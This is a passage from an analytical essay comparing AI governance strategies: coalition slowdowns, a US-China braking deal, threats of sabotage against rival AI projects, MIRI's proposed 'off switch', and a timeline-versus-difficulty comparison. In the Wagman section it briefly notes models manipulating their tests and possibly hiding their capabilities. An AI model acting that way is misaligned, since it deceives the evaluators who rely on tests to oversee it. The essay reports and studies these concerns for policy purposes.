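A small group can stop or slow down first and then press others to join. Under Amodei's plan, for example, companies in democracies would agree on limits before their governments approach authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei outlined American legislation to support this plan. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to testing and audits, and give evaluators access. The law would also regulate the pace of development, with a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. In Yudkowsky's terms, the law would need a majority, but only in Congress. Unlike a voluntary pact, it would bind American companies that didn't agree to it.

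Amodei also relies on setting an example for other companies, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. That is believable for inexpensive practices that attract staff, but less so for a long halt, which would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

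If outsiders don't follow, the members of the group lose ground to them, as a lone leader would. But the members keep their positions relative to one another, which makes joining much easier for a company than stopping alone. How long they can hold out depends on their lead over the best outsider, so most plans for a small coalition also include a way to slow outsiders, usually export controls. These controls add to China's suspicion that a slowdown is meant to keep it in second place.

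The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, its governance can't be limited to one group of democracies. It calls for the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major advance in capability. The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would help set the standards, and a body with wider legitimacy would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

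This is a good objection to a coalition that plans to stay small. As training gets cheaper, countries that had no say in the rules will eventually be able to build frontier models, and they will have less reason to respect those rules. The objection is weaker against starting small, because most of the General Assembly's 193 members couldn't build a frontier model this decade, and waiting for them would delay a slowdown by the few countries that can.

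### Wagman's brakes

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a narrower deal between the two countries that matter most. She thinks they are unlikely to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses, but don't need to. Both would suffer if they lost control of a system that could copy itself or build its own successors. She would therefore have them negotiate when to slow or stop AI development, leaving aside how fast it should otherwise move.

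The two governments would agree in advance on early warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and sudden increases in the use of computing power. If the signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is in each country's interest.

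The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group she chaired, suggests how a few countries might impose such costs. The G7 countries set it up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Although it isn't based on a treaty, more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks become wary of customers in places on its published lists. But banks can easily turn away business from a small economy. It would be more expensive for the United States and China to cut each other off, and those are the two countries Wagman's deal would have to restrain.

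The proposal has an advantage over a halt because nobody has to stop on the day of signing. If a country later brakes while its rival cheats, it loses ground only until it finds out. Setting the levels that trigger braking is harder. AI's share of research is a matter of degree, and the signs are already visible. Anthropic's engineers are merging eight times as much code as in 2024, so a limit set at a fivefold increase would already require braking, while one set at twentyfold would not. The companies that would have to stop also hold most of the data, and a model that manipulates its tests may hide the progress the tests are meant to reveal. If two governments left the levels vague to get a signature, they would have to settle them later, just as one of them was about to pull ahead.

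### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Some strategists think states can restrain each other without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a major power will sabotage a rival's project to build an AI that could dominate it or escape control, and that since every power expects this, none will openly bid for supremacy. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers.

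Their ladder of threats starts with spying on developers' messages and devices. Next comes covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, is a precedent for this. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think defence is impractical because building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

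*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium triggered by dangerous abilities such as hacking, because armies want those abilities. Each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. A capable state can threaten sabotage without anyone's cooperation, and it wouldn't fall behind as it would if it stopped its own work. But if the threat fails, the state must either attack or back down.

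MIRI's *Summary* of its research on governing AI objects that a state would have to spot a threatening project and disable it before it became dangerous, which could be difficult. The attacks might also start a war. And countries that had given up on dominating one another might still build very capable systems, including ones they couldn't control, for commercial reasons.

Nobody has settled what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining the thresholds among the "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended ones that no technical fix will solve. To see why this matters, suppose that ten out of 100 large projects are dangerous, and that spies correctly flag nine of them but also flag 18 of the 90 harmless ones. If every flagged project were attacked, two-thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects, and the victims would know they had done nothing to justify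 it.

Covert sabotage also makes a poor deterrent. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which gives an attacker cover, but a developer that blames bad luck will try again. Stealing a rival's model, which is on the same rung of the ladder as covert sabotage, would leave two countries with the dangerous system instead of one.

To reduce mistakes, Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres in remote places, a series of escalating responses that every side understands, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They think the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand such inspections. Perhaps it would, but the rivals would then have to agree on what is forbidden and let each other check, which is most of what a treaty requires. Sabotage looks more useful as a last resort for enforcing a written agreement, as in MIRI's draft, than as a substitute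 for one.

### Building the brakes before deciding to use them

MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" before deciding whether to use it. The switch is a set of technical, legal and institutional arrangements for shutting down dangerous projects and checking that nobody is running others. These could take years to build, so a government that waited until it wanted a halt might be unable to bring one about. Building the switch requires much less consensus than a halt, because people who think a halt is unnecessary can still agree that the world should be capable of one.

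One country can begin alone. If others don't follow, it has spent money and effort but hasn't fallen behind, because it hasn't stopped anything. MIRI imagines that a serious accident might then lead the United States to pause briefly by itself and use the pause as leverage for a global one, if it were confident that other countries' systems weren't yet dangerous. Starting soon also helps, because tracking chips is practical while a few companies control the supply, and MIRI warns that it will become much less so if the industry spreads.

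People who doubt that a slowdown is wise have proposed some of the same work. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its harms. They look for measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger proves small, would hardly slow the spread of existing AI, and wouldn't put careful laboratories or countries at a disadvantage.

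Verification is their clearest case. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it, and none of the technology is mature. Their proposed consortium of government, industry and charitable funders would give researchers access to AI hardware, since a single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams with small clusters sign mock agreements about how to use them. Teams would win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This would expose weak methods before any government relied on them.

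They cite Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, as a precedent. Work on Vela began in 1959, four years before the test ban treaty, and the first satellites went up about a week after the treaty took effect.

Other recommendations would help even if nobody needed to slow down. They include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, $80 million a year for an early-warning system for new diseases, and $37–50 million for a small data centre secure enough to keep hostile states from stealing the models inside it. At those figures, all three would cost $201–214 million in the first year, less than half a percent of the annual revenue Anthropic was projecting in mid-2026.

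The 23 proposals from Fist and colleagues also include tighter chip controls and more spying on Chinese companies, officials and research leaders. They argue that a longer American lead would give Washington more leverage in talks. An American who doubts the danger may not regret adopting these measures, but the measures could make China less willing to sign the agreement that the verification research is meant to support. Governments could fund that research without adopting the rest.

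The main risk of preparing is that politicians will do it instead of deciding. They can fund a consortium, say they have taken the problem seriously and leave the pace of development alone. Companies might even take more risks if they believed someone else could stop them in time. Governments could also misuse the switch, just as they could misuse the powers in MIRI's draft treaty. A government can reduce these dangers by publishing beforehand what would trigger a halt and who may order it. That raises the problem of thresholds again, but officials would at least be working on it before an emergency.

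### Does the choice depend on timelines and difficulty?

One published comparison of strategies tries to identify when a moratorium is the right choice. The main alternative it considers is cooperative development, in which companies and governments keep building AI but share safety rules and concentrate on defences. In a third strategy, one country or alliance races for a decisive lead. The comparison rates each strategy under different assumptions about how soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make safe. The difficulty scale runs from problems that existing methods can solve to problems nobody can solve.

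Cooperative development works best when AI is fairly easy to make safe and more than 20 years away. Racing looks better when AI is easy or moderately hard to make safe and less than five years away. A moratorium is best when AI is very hard to make safe, unless there is plenty of time. It is also best when AI is about to arrive and the world has had no chance to prepare, even if AI is easy to make safe, because people could still misuse such a powerful technology.

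These ratings assume that the person choosing knows both the date and the difficulty, but nobody does. A reader objected that even a modest chance of great difficulty favours a moratorium, since a catastrophe is so much worse than a delay. The authors agreed that uncertainty would strengthen the case for a moratorium, but replied that a half-successful one could be the worst outcome, because careful developers would slow down while careless ones continued.

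Some made-up chances of catastrophe show how much depends on that reply:

| Strategy | If AI is easy to make safe | If AI is hard to make safe |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | 5% | 50% |
| A moratorium that holds | 2% | 10% |
| A moratorium that fails | 10% | 60% |

If the two cases are equally likely, cooperative development carries a 27.5% chance of catastrophe, and attempting a moratorium is safer if it has at least a 26% chance of holding. If there is only a 10% chance that AI is hard to make safe, the moratorium needs a 45% chance of holding. Counting the benefits that people would lose by waiting would raise both thresholds. Still, someone who gives a moratorium a 60% chance of holding would try it under both assumptions, and someone who gives it 10% would try it under neither. The ratings don't account for the chance that a moratorium would fail, because they are based on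 the assumption that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no other reason to prefer one.

Timing is another difficulty, because the comparison favours a moratorium most strongly when AI is very close, which is when governments have the least time to negotiate one. The comparison acknowledges this and suggests arranging a halt in advance that would begin at an agreed trigger, such as AI that can fully replace human scientists. This would work only if the means to halt development had already been built.

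When superintelligence arrives also depends partly on what people do. A country that races because it expects superintelligence in three years makes that date more likely. If a few leaders slowed down together, it might take five or six years instead. It is therefore a mistake to forecast the date first and then choose a strategy to fit it.

According to the comparison, a country in doubt should start with cooperative development, because it can switch to either of the other two options later. But a moratorium gets harder to enforce as chip factories spread and training becomes cheaper. A government that cooperated for ten years before deciding to stop might need twenty parties to agree, when two or three would have been enough at the start.
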